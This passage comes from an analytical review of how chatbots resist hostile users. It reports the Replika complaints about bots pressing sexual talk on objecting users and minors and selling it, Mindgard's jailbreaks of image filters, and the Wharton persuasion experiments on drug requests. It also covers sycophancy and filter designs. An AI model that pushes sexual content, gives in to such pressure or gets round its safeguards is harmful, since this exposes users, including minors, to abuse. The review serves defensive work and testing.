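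About 40% of the 800 reviews give no useful detail. The others describe several patterns, and a review could count towards more than one:

- The bot carried on after the user objected (177 reviews).
- It sent sexual pictures that nobody had asked for, or asked the user for photos (106).
- It started a romantic or sexual conversation and then advertised a paid subscription (93).
- It ignored the controls that should have stopped it (85).
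- It turned sexual very early, sometimes in its first few messages (79).

In the third pattern, the sexual bargaining came from the app rather than the user, and the app made further sexual talk conditional on payment. Some users received a blurred picture followed by an offer to subscribe. The controls that failed included telling the bot to stop, downvoting its messages and choosing a relationship such as friend or sibling. One reviewer had picked "brother" to avoid advances and got them anyway. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

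The timing of the complaints suggests that the company's decisions contributed heavily. In September 2022, Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies, and complaints rose sharply. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews, apparently in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male characters. (The paper also gives December 2023 for the peak, but its data end before then.) Complaints fell significantly after Italy's data protection agency intervened and the developers restricted erotic role-play. Press coverage could have affected how many people complained. The researchers also had no access to the conversations, so they couldn't check whether a reviewer had flirted first or measure how often this happened per conversation.

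Even so, 800 complaints are enough to show a fault that most robustness tests would miss, because testers usually send a forbidden request and watch how the bot responds. The user who chose "brother" sent no such request. A test for this fault would have a user talk about ordinary things for a while, perhaps after choosing a platonic setting, and record whether the bot brings up sex.

### Sexual bargaining as a separate category

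None of the studies discussed here measures sexual bargaining by users separately. Cercas Curry and Rieser come closest with their category of sexual requests and demands, but demands are different from offers, and their test did not involve negotiation. Chu and colleagues detected sexual language whether or not the user attached a condition to it. The Chatbot Arena and Reddit studies did not count bargaining separately either.

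To count bargaining, a reviewer would have to read each conversation and note what the user offered or threatened to withhold, what he wanted in return, and whether he lowered his demand after a refusal. The newcomer's first message would count because he makes his answer about the soil depend on the flirting. Simply asking for a sexual story would not count as bargaining.

### Graphic images from ChatGPT in 2026

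In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexually explicit and violent images. They slightly changed a popular prompt that people had been sharing as a joke, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The images included sexual violence and people in captivity. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most alarmed that the prompt contained no specific instructions about such subjects.

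The team also made nude images of real people, although OpenAI had said it had solved this problem. Mindgard had told OpenAI about a similar problem months earlier, on 28 January, when it reported a way to put real and fictitious people into sexualised positions, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that OpenAI added protections against similar requests after the BBC contacted the company. Mindgard replied that small changes to the wording could still get past these protections.

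The joke prompt is hard to classify as an obscene request because it didn't explicitly ask for anything obscene. A filter that checks only the request would have little reason to block it, so the system has to catch the finished picture. OpenAI's image tool is supposed to do this. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, describes three checks. A language model screens the request before it reaches the image model, a second model checks all the text and pictures going in, and the same model checks the result before the user sees it.

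OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, an unsafe image got through for 2.07% of prompts with Images 2.0, the April version, and for 0.52% and 1.04% with the two new models. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 193 prompts, which would mean four unsafe images with the old version and one and two with the new models.

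In the same test, protection against sexual prompts depended largely on blocking. With the better of the new models, 89.1% of sexual prompts produced no picture and only 10.4% produced a harmless one, whereas 87.7% of hateful prompts produced a harmless picture. If a sexual prompt gets past the filters, there may be less reason to expect a harmless picture.

A failure rate of about 2% for Images 2.0 is compatible with Mindgard's findings, because OpenAI ran a fixed list of prompts, while Mindgard was looking for one that worked and didn't need to count failures. OpenAI also warns that its figures don't describe normal use, since very few users write prompts like these. Neither result measures what share of ChatGPT users could get a forbidden image if they tried.

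In July, Mindgard told Axios that the same technique worked on Grok and sent a video as evidence. Axios tried the prompt itself, and Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true. If each attempt had a 1-in-50 chance of working, a journalist who tried the prompt 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing only refusals. A user who tried it 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture simply by repeating it, without any bargaining.

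*OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 14 October 2026) reports that newer image models from both companies have a similar weakness, and that the researchers' method works fairly consistently. If that is right, OpenAI's 0.52% was a poor guide to what a determined user could do five weeks later.

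## Why does ordinary persuasion work on a chatbot?

Praise, false authority and small requests that lead to larger ones can get a language model to do things it would otherwise refuse, even though it owes nobody a favour and has no reputation to protect. The best evidence comes from two experiments led by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They show that social pressure can change what a model does, but they are weaker evidence of why this happens, and neither took place on a forum.

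### Seven kinds of pressure on GPT-4o mini

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion that one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had described in people. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic.

For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive message and a control message of similar length and tone, with the persuasive element removed or weakened. In the authority pair, an expert vouched for the request in one message and someone without expertise did in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to a request, a principle and one of the two versions, for 28 combinations of 1,000 conversations each. They needed that many conversations because the model can answer the same message differently each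 time. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each reply complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| Principle | What the user does | Insult: control → persuasion | Drug: control → persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Says an expert vouches for the request | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | Gets a milder request granted first | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% |
| Liking | Praises the model | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
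| Reciprocity | Does the model a favour first | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | Claims that time is short | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof | Claims that most others comply | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
| Unity | Claims a close bond with the model | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

On average, the model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. Compliance rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was flattery with the drug request, where compliance was already almost 100%.

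Compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the controls, although the request was the same every time. The control for flattery praised humans instead of the model, and the model almost always complied. A change of wording with no obvious persuasive purpose could therefore matter as much as the persuasion. Only the control for commitment consisted of the request alone, so the 33.3% is not the rate for a plain request. With the request alone, the model gave the insult 18.8% of the time and the drug instructions 0.7%.

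The researchers ran another 70,000 conversations with three other insults and two other drugs. The average increase fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment was still the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied between sets of requests.

### Three newer models and six drugs

The second experiment in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three ran with reasoning switched on, so they worked through the request in writing before they answered. The researchers dropped the insults and asked only for help making regulated substances.

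The researchers chose the substances from official US lists, grouped them by type and tried every candidate in a pilot. They then drew one from each of six groups, excluding any for which the models always refused or always complied. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and message version, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control messages to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Because of how the researchers chose the substances, the 35.3% does not estimate how often these models help with drug requests in general.

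The scoring also changed. A judging model sorted replies into no, partial and full compliance, where a partial reply named ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the headline rates count any degree of compliance and that human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations. Their scores correlated with the judge's at about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, so some individual labels are wrong.

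| Principle | Control | Persuasion | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

The researchers' online summary gives compliance rates by principle but not by model. It reports that compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and that 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with a request about a steroid 6% of the time when it came from a stranger and 66% of the time when it came from a supposed relative. That 60-point increase is nearly three times the average for unity.

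The table does not reliably rank the principles, because a different message using the same principle might have worked better or worse. Researchers can address this by wording each kind of pressure in several ways. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* uses three versions of each in simulated hospital tasks.

The controls complicate these results further. In the published example, the control for commitment is again the bare request. If that was true throughout, the models complied with a bare request 47% of the time. Authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all raised compliance above their own controls, but not above 47%. For example, posing as a relative worked much better than posing as a stranger, but no better than simply asking. The social cues clearly affected the models, but an attacker would have gained nothing from those four messages. Only commitment, social proof and scarcity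 did better than the bare request, and the scarcity control also did better without any time pressure.

### Have models become harder to persuade?

The average increase was 39 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant, though not immune. They may be right, but the models, requests, scoring and messages all changed between the experiments. The second experiment also had no conversations with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from it what reasoning contributed.

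The researchers suggest that the insults in the first experiment were an easier request. This explains little of the difference, because persuasion raised compliance by 38 points for lidocaine alone, almost the same as for the insult. The choice of drugs could still matter, since lidocaine is a common anaesthetic, while the later list included an opiate and an anabolic steroid.

Changing the messages may have made the newer models look easier to persuade than they were. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when these models detected a tactic. One reasoning trace described the user as trying to flatter the model. The researchers therefore made the pressure subtler, for example by hiding a deadline among routine details. With the blunt messages from the first experiment, compliance might have risen by less than 16 points, or even fallen.

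A pilot in the first paper gives a cleaner comparison. It repeated the earlier requests and messages with GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, across 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of them, GPT-4o complied every time with the control message, and in ten it never complied with either message. Meincke and colleagues left those out, and in the remaining 27 compliance rose from 23% to 33%. If the omitted combinations count as no change, the average increase across all 49 was about 6 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini gives about 31 points. The two models were released within weeks of each other in 2024, so the difference is not due to one being from a newer generation.

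A small increase in compliance doesn't necessarily mean good resistance either. If a model already complies every time, persuasion can't raise its compliance rate, as happened in those 12 combinations. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to argue for harmful positions such as support for radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without a jailbreak. Flattery could hardly have raised Gemini's rate, so a study that reported only the increase would have made it look resistant.

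The second experiment does support the narrower conclusion that persuasion worked on models from three companies that train them separately, even when the models reasoned first. These are among the companies' cheaper models, the kind a small forum is likely to use.

### Four possible mechanisms

Meincke and colleagues say they can only speculate about why persuasion works. The four main explanations are the earlier turns of a conversation, the role that a model plays, training for helpfulness, and habits learned from text. Experimenters have directly varied the first two, but the evidence for the others is circumstantial.

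To make a model helpful, developers train it towards the answers human raters prefer, which tend to be polite and cooperative. When a user presents a forbidden request as a reasonable favour, this training conflicts with the training to refuse, and the model may comply. *When the market asks no price* cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which leading models were 50% more sycophantic than people, and affirmed users' actions even when these involved manipulation or deception. The research shows that models are sycophantic, but not that training on ratings caused this or that sycophancy weakens refusals.

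**Habits learned from text.** Models learn to predict human writing, in which people often defer to experts, return favours and make exceptions for relatives. A model may learn that agreement usually follows such cues. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, gives the same explanation. It fits the Wharton results, in which principles from human psychology worked on software. But some neutral control messages also worked, which suggests that part of the effect comes from sensitivity to wording of any kind.

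Two of the Wharton researchers told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something when told that a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. We would expect this if models had learned from people following other people. However, the social-proof message in the first experiment described how other language models had behaved, and it raised compliance with the drug request from 1.0% to 17.5%, so the claim can't be true of every model. A direct test would compare two models trained on the same text, except that one model's text would leave out examples of people giving in to pressure.

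A model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own messages. If the assistant has already answered a similar question, another answer is a more natural continuation than a refusal. This can happen even if the model has no wish to appear consistent. This explanation has the best support, because the experiments varied the earlier turns and the replies changed with them. Commitment raised compliance to 100% in the first experiment and produced the largest increase in the second.

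Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the persuasive version contained an extra question and answer that the control lacked. Researchers would need a second control, in which the model first answers an unrelated question, to find out whether the milder concession matters or whether any friendly exchange would have the same effect.

**An adopted persona** changes which reply seems to fit. A chatbot that would refuse to tell a crude joke as a polite assistant might tell it as a foul-mouthed pirate in a story. Grok's users got past its filters this way, by giving it a character or a tone to copy. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations between AI agents, those with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests. An assigned role can evidently weaken resistance even when the role itself doesn't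 call for rude or dangerous behaviour. The second Wharton experiment cannot measure this effect, because the several messages that cast the model as a chemistry student did so in the control version as well.

### Does resistance wear down over a long conversation?

If earlier turns shape later replies, a patient user might gradually overcome a chatbot's resistance. Some evidence supports this, though the best of it concerns facts rather than refusals.

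Erosion means that the same request becomes more likely to work because of what came before it, which is different from having more attempts. The Wharton experiments show this after one earlier exchange, so they can't show what happens after thirty exchanges.

Researchers from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology examined persistence more directly, according to Republic World's *New Study Finds Claude Pushes Back, Gemini and DeepSeek Cave In* (2026). A model first wrote true and false statements about a film or book, then checked them without being told which ones it had written. A user then presented the false ones as true. Claude resisted most consistently, GPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek often agreed and even elaborated on scenes that did not exist. Persistent nudging increased agreement with the false statements by nearly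 29%.

Some models accepted claims that they had already identified as false, so ignorance was not the only reason they gave in. But little is at stake when a model agrees with a false claim about a film. Developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous or sexual requests, and those refusals may hold up longer under pressure than answers about a film's plot.

*Playing with the dials of belief*, a review of how chatbots influence people, describes a related drift in which models increasingly mirror the user's language and framing as a conversation grows. Their personas can also shift with more use and more remembered context. It is therefore plausible that refusals could weaken over time, especially in a companion bot that remembers months of conversation, but these findings don't establish how large the effect is or how many messages it takes.

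Researchers could test whether a conversation's length or the user's pressure makes a chatbot more compliant by making the same forbidden request in the first, tenth or thirtieth message of separate conversations. In some, the earlier messages would be small talk, and in others the user would keep pressing. Length would be the problem if compliance rose after small talk alone, and pressure would be if it rose only after pressing.

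### From scripted messages to forum users

An operator can't apply the Wharton percentages directly to a forum. The researchers wrote the messages in advance and sent each one hundreds of times. Real users improvise, usually less carefully, but they can also read a refusal and try something else. The percentages could therefore be too high for a bored visitor and too low for a determined one.

The requests also differed. The later experiment asked only about regulated drugs, and a model's training may be stricter or looser on sexual requests or insults. The selection of substances matters again because persuasion can have the most effect when a model is already inconsistent. If a model always refuses a request, the same message may have no effect, as in the ten GPT-4o combinations where it never complied.

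Finally, the experiments tested models rather than deployed chatbots. The conversations may have bypassed the filters that a consumer app would apply, and no forum operator's system prompt reinforced the rules. An output filter could block a drug recipe however politely the user asked for it, but it would help less against flirting.

Suppose the gardening forum's bot writes a sexual story in 2% of attempts when people ask plainly. Adding the experiment's 16 percentage points would raise that to 18%. Expressed as odds, the same increase was a factor of about 1.9, which would raise 2% to just under 4%. The experiment doesn't show which calculation to use, and both may be wrong for that bot, so the operator would have to test it.

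### Is sexual bargaining reciprocity or commitment?

The newcomer seems to be using reciprocity when he offers to describe his soil in return for dirty talk, and commitment when he uses a joking compliment he received to argue for a sexual story. Neither Wharton experiment included requests for sexual content, so the idea that sexual bargaining works through these principles is untested.

Reciprocity is a poorer match for haggling than commitment is. In the experiments, the user did a favour first and then made a request, whereas the newcomer proposes a trade and withholds his side until the bot complies. Reciprocity also had one of the smallest effects in both experiments. Commitment, which more closely resembles step-by-step haggling, had a much larger effect, so if either principle carries over, a small concession from the bot is probably more dangerous than the user's offer. The experiments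 did not cover haggling downwards, where people demand something extreme and then settle for less.

A simpler explanation for the soil offer is that the bot might comply because of its instructions, not reciprocity. The operator has told it to find out what soil the newcomer has, and the newcomer has made dirty talk the way to find out. A tester could separate these explanations by making the same sexual request in four kinds of conversation: with no lead-in, with the offer, after a small flirtatious concession, and after an innocent exchange of the same length. Repeating the offer with a bot that has no instruction to ask about soil would then show whether the instruction was the reason the first bot complied.

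## What can an operator do, and what does it cost?

The easiest defence against the newcomer's offer may be to let the bot drop the soil question. If its instructions allow it to name a few plants that grow almost anywhere and stop there, he has nothing to trade. None of the studies discussed here tested this, but it takes one line in the system prompt, and the forum loses only an answer it probably wasn't going to get. Most other defences take more computing or staff time, or block more harmless messages by mistake.

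### What the bot learns and reads

A chatbot that learns directly from its users can pick up their insults, as Tay did. The operator can instead save conversations and train on them only after people have checked them. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) did this with recruited crowd workers, who tried to goad chatbots into offensive replies and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other workers then checked the labels. In the resulting 5,784 conversations, about 40% of the messages were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. A filter trained on the conversations worked better than earlier ones. The models are long out of date, but an operator could follow the same procedure today.

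Xu and colleagues also warn that removing all abuse from the training data can backfire. Their models often copied the user's words, so a model that had never learned how to answer abuse might repeat it. They therefore kept abusive messages in the data and paired them with suitable replies. All this takes labour and time, and a bot trained this way won't know jokes that appear after its training.

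A bot that never retrains on its users can have a similar fault if it searches for its own old posts, as Grok did when it gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. The operator can prevent some of this by excluding the bot's past replies from its search results.

The usual defence against prompt injection is to put posts and profiles between markers and tell the model that nothing inside them counts as an instruction. This costs very little, so operators should do it, but the research Willison reports suggests that models sometimes follow those instructions anyway. Markers also wouldn't have stopped Grok from repeating the statements in users' profiles. Leaving out text the bot doesn't need is safer. The gardening bot may need a member's location, but not his "about me" box.

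### Limits on what the bot can publish

Code outside the model can enforce some rules even when a user's prompts get the model to break them. The operator can withhold image tools from the bot, or block it from mentioning other members so that nobody can use it to insult them. The software could also hold back any reply that shares ten consecutive words with a profile or a user's message. This filter would have caught many of the posts that users dictated to Tay and Grok. It would miss short slurs and paraphrases, and it would sometimes block a reply that quotes a member's question.

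The most limited bots can only choose from prepared answers. A user can't talk such a bot into writing a sexual story, but the bot also can't work out why that user's tomato plant has yellow leaves. There are no published measurements of how many failures such limits prevent. Measurement is hardly necessary for the most drastic limits, since a bot without an image tool cannot publish an altered photograph. Operators should remove abilities the bot doesn't need before paying for a filter to monitor them.

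### Filters built for weapons

Filters screen the requests a bot receives and the replies it drafts for forbidden content. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results on such filters, for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on artificial conversations generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

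According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The success rate comes from automated tests, while the refusal figure comes from 5,000 real conversations on Claude.ai, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's accompanying announcement, which has the same title, adds that an earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests.

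*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three newer ones. Testers looked for a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about weapons. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the first design |
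|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe inside the model, then a stronger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers had beaten the separate filters by disguising the answer to look harmless without the question. The second design checks the reply in the context of the conversation. A forum's filter could use the same approach to catch a bot that agrees with a hateful remark.

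The third design saves money by running a light filter on every exchange and sending only about 10% of them to a stronger filter. The light filter can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything itself. The last design replaces the light filter with a probe, which adds almost no computing because it is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. Anthropic puts the extra computing for the whole system at roughly 1%.

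The saving is clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the testers' rewards during the project.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares the new system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% rate of the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues ran for comparison. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the filter judged real messages to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Some of the messages it flagged may have been genuine attacks, in which case it wrongly flagged even fewer than 0.05%.

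A filter's results on weapons questions are weak evidence of how well a filter would handle sexual bargaining. Harmless gardening questions rarely involve nerve agents, but a compliment can gradually turn into flirting, and forums differ on how much flirting they allow. A filter for sexual talk may also wrongly block "naked ladies", a common name for an autumn-flowering bulb. A forum operator therefore shouldn't expect a filter for flirting to have a refusal rate as low as 0.05%.

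### Filters that follow an operator's own policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model checks messages against a written policy, and an operator could describe sexual bargaining in that policy. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger version F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two general moderation tests. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.) Neither score is for sexual bargaining, and precision falls wherever offending messages are rarer than in the test. OpenAI warns that the model can be slow and expensive, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better.

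Checks by reasoning models accounted for as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only what they flag to a slower model. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design, but its 1% figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 16%, which covers more kinds of harm and is a share of total computing rather than an addition to it.

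### Two harmless messages for every attack

Because attacks are rare, a filter that wrongly blocks just 1% of harmless messages can block more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose the gardening bot receives 10,000 messages, of which 50 (0.5%) are attacks. The filter wrongly blocks about 100 of the 9,950 harmless messages. Even if it catches all 50 attacks, two thirds of the messages it blocks are harmless.

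To solve this problem, the operator needs fewer false alarms, since the filter already catches every attack. If it wrongly blocked only 0.05% of harmless messages, it would block about five of them.

If mistakes fell at random, the first filter would have about a 26% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of a member's 30 messages, and the second would have a 1.5% chance. But mistakes usually affect the same few people repeatedly, such as gardeners who write about the flowers called naked ladies.

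The survey by Grosse and Ebert suggests that wrong refusals also prompt some attempts to get past the filter. If half of the 100 blocked gardeners reworded their questions, the forum would record 50 more attempts to evade the filter, as many as the original attacks.

An operator can accept different error rates for different harms. A filter for flirtatious jokes can be lenient, because missing an occasional one does little damage. Many false alarms may be acceptable in order to catch sexual content about minors. For harms between these extremes, the software can send a doubtful message to a stronger filter or a moderator instead of blocking it.

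### Limits on rate and length

Limiting the number of messages makes persistence less likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1-in-50 chance of working, a user limited to ten attempts has an 18% chance of success.

The weapons tests give a rough idea of how much a message limit could slow a skilled attacker. The testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, which is about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. With a limit of 20 messages a day, that many attempts would have taken nearly six months. An attacker could shorten this by opening more accounts, so the limit works best where accounts take some effort to create. It doesn't stop someone from copying a jailbreak that already works.

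A strict message limit also blocks an enthusiastic beginner who asks 30 questions on her first day. The operator could avoid most such cases by counting only messages the bot declined.

A limit on conversation length makes the model start afresh, without the small concessions a user may have built up. The commitment results from Wharton make it plausible that this helps, but the user can ask for the first concession again, and none of the studies discussed here found the best limit. Members also lose useful context when the bot forgets a long discussion of a sick plant. The software could carry over the facts about the soil and light but leave out the bot's earlier replies.

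### Ending an abusive conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that two of its models could end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the feature as mainly a response to concern for the models, but also relevant to safeguards. The company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but it regards letting them leave potentially distressing exchanges as an easy precaution. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls a pattern of apparent distress with users who wanted harmful content. In simulations where it could end conversations, it tended to end harmful ones. The tests recorded the model's behaviour and self-reports, which can't establish whether it feels anything.

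Claude may end a conversation only if the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It is not supposed to end one when people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Under this rule, a bot should keep talking to someone like the Reddit user who threatened suicide over snail noises.

After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing protects people from losing a long and valuable conversation, but it makes ending conversations a weak defence against jailbreaks, since an attacker can return to the point before the refusal and try again. Anthropic does not report how often Claude ends conversations or whether people behave better afterwards.

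On a public forum, ending the conversation would achieve very little if the newcomer could tag the bot again a minute later. The software would have to ignore his account for a while, perhaps an hour at first and a day after that. Being ignored by mistake would be much worse for an innocent member than a wrong refusal, so the bot should need stronger evidence to ignore someone than to decline a request.

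### Human review and quick removal

If a moderator has to approve every reply before publication, the forum avoids most failures that a person would recognise, but everyone has to wait for the moderator. Reviewing 400 replies a day at 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes. If a filter picks out 5% of them for review, the moderator needs only five minutes but never sees the failures the filter misses.

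An operator can instead publish replies at once and remove bad ones quickly. A report button could hide a reply until a moderator has looked at it, though hostile members could use it to hide good replies too. Many bot replies attract few readers at first, as Mei and colleagues found with Grok, so a moderator who acts within an hour may often remove a bad reply before many people see it. This won't help if the person who provoked the reply has already taken a screenshot. The software should save the reply and its thread before hiding the reply, or the operator won't be able to find the cause.

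### Choosing a tone

When the newcomer makes his offer, the bot could calmly ask about the soil again, set a firm boundary ("I don't do that here, but I can help with plants"), apologise for being unable to help, or give a bare refusal. None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned these four replies to real users, so we don't know which works best, and the evidence for each is indirect.

| Reply | Evidence | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
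|---|---|---|
| Calm reply | Many hostile Reddit users gave up on bots that stayed calm | Every bot was calm |
| Firm boundary | In 2018, raters preferred a polite refusal to most other replies | The raters were onlookers |
| Apology | Hostility was more common after apologies on Chatbot Arena | Bots often apologise after a bad answer |
| Bare refusal | Hostility was also more common after refusals | People who get refusals may already be hostile |

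Foote and colleagues recorded less hostility in their second wave, when the bots were less accusatory, but the researchers had also changed the invitation and other things.

An operator who has to choose now could reasonably combine the first two, with a calm tone, a clear statement of what the bot won't do and an offer to continue. An honest member would then know that a rule blocked the request, and a joker would get little worth sharing. Xu and colleagues tried two other substitutes for a blocked reply. One was a fixed message thanking the user for talking, which would sound odd after an insult. The other suggested a new subject, chosen at random from 1,087 safe ones. A sudden change of subject may deflect a troll, but if the filter has blocked a gardener's harmless question, she won't know that she could reword it.

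A proper experiment would vary only the wording of the bot's refusals. Researchers could then record whether the user's next message was hostile, whether the user repeated the request, and whether honest members came back. To detect a fall in hostile user replies from 30% to 20%, they would need about 290 refusals for each tone by the usual statistical standards. If they tested four tones and attacks made up 0.5% of messages, they would have to collect more than 230,000 messages, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a small forum.

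### Training against simulated hostile users

Developers can use another model to play difficult users and look for weaknesses before real users find them. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks such as booking trains and changing orders. Some simulated users asked for impossible services, chatted about other things or sent half-finished messages. Others became impatient when the agent failed or took too long, and insulted, threatened or hurried it. Each setback made them more likely to get angry.

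The agents completed markedly fewer tasks with uncooperative simulated users, even though these users still supplied every detail the agents needed. Small models that Shim and colleagues trained only on cooperative users improved much less with uncooperative ones. The agents also transferred difficult users to human staff so often that the researchers dropped eight tasks in which a transfer was the correct solution. An operator who lets the bot decide when to call a moderator may therefore get many unnecessary calls.

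The study measured task completion, which is only part of robustness. An agent that booked the right train while insulting the passenger would still have counted as a success.

Other researchers train the bot against the simulated user. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, argue that bots do well in simulations partly because the users are too easy to please. Their method trains the user as well as the bot. The bot earns a reward when the user's estimated beliefs and intentions move towards the bot's goal, and loses some of it for misjudging them. The user earns a reward for resisting, but a separate judge also scores whether each answer is rational, which discourages the user from refusing everything.

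In a task where the bot asks for a charity donation, a small model trained this way succeeded with 78.8% of difficult users, compared with 57.6% after ordinary training on example conversations. The advantage was smaller when bargaining over second-hand goods, where the success rates were 62.1% and 55.8%. In emotional support, the same model succeeded with 100% of the difficult users and 99.0% of the easy ones, which suggests that this task didn't include very difficult users.

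These users are reluctant rather than abusive, and the bot is learning to change their minds. That skill might help the gardening bot persuade a shy member to describe her soil, but it doesn't show that the bot would turn down the newcomer, since a persuasive bot can still be easy to manipulate.

In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a game companion against a simulated user who could end the chat. They built this user from real conversations between players and game characters. After each reply, the companion's reward depended on how likely the user was to stay. The reward fell to zero when the estimated chance of leaving reached 50%, a threshold that dropped to about 42% by the end of training.

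Five experts then played four kinds of difficult user and rated the models from 1 to 4. With aggressive users, the score rose from 3.76 before this training to 3.87 after. With users who attempted a jailbreak, every model scored a perfect 4.00, including the one without the training. The jailbreak scores therefore show no improvement, although Peng and colleagues write that their method did better with all four kinds of user. The experts' attacks may have been too easy. The gain with aggressive users is small, and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

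Rewarding a bot for keeping people talking could cause trouble on a forum. The newcomer is more likely to keep typing if the bot flirts with him, so the bot may learn to flirt. The researchers told their companion to refuse illegal, political and unethical requests, but those categories don't cover a joking compliment. A forum operator who used this method would have to subtract points from the reward when the bot breaks the forum's rules.

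All this training depends on simulated users behaving like real ones. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell simulated users of a mental health chatbot from real ones, then improved the simulator until that model did much worse. The rates of different failures in the simulation correlated strongly with the real ones, so the simulator can show which faults are common and which are rare, but its rates could still all be too low. People who seek support also behave differently from people who want to embarrass a bot. A forum operator could make the same comparison for hostile users, but would first need records of how real ones had treated the bot.

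## Which tests outside the laboratory show what?

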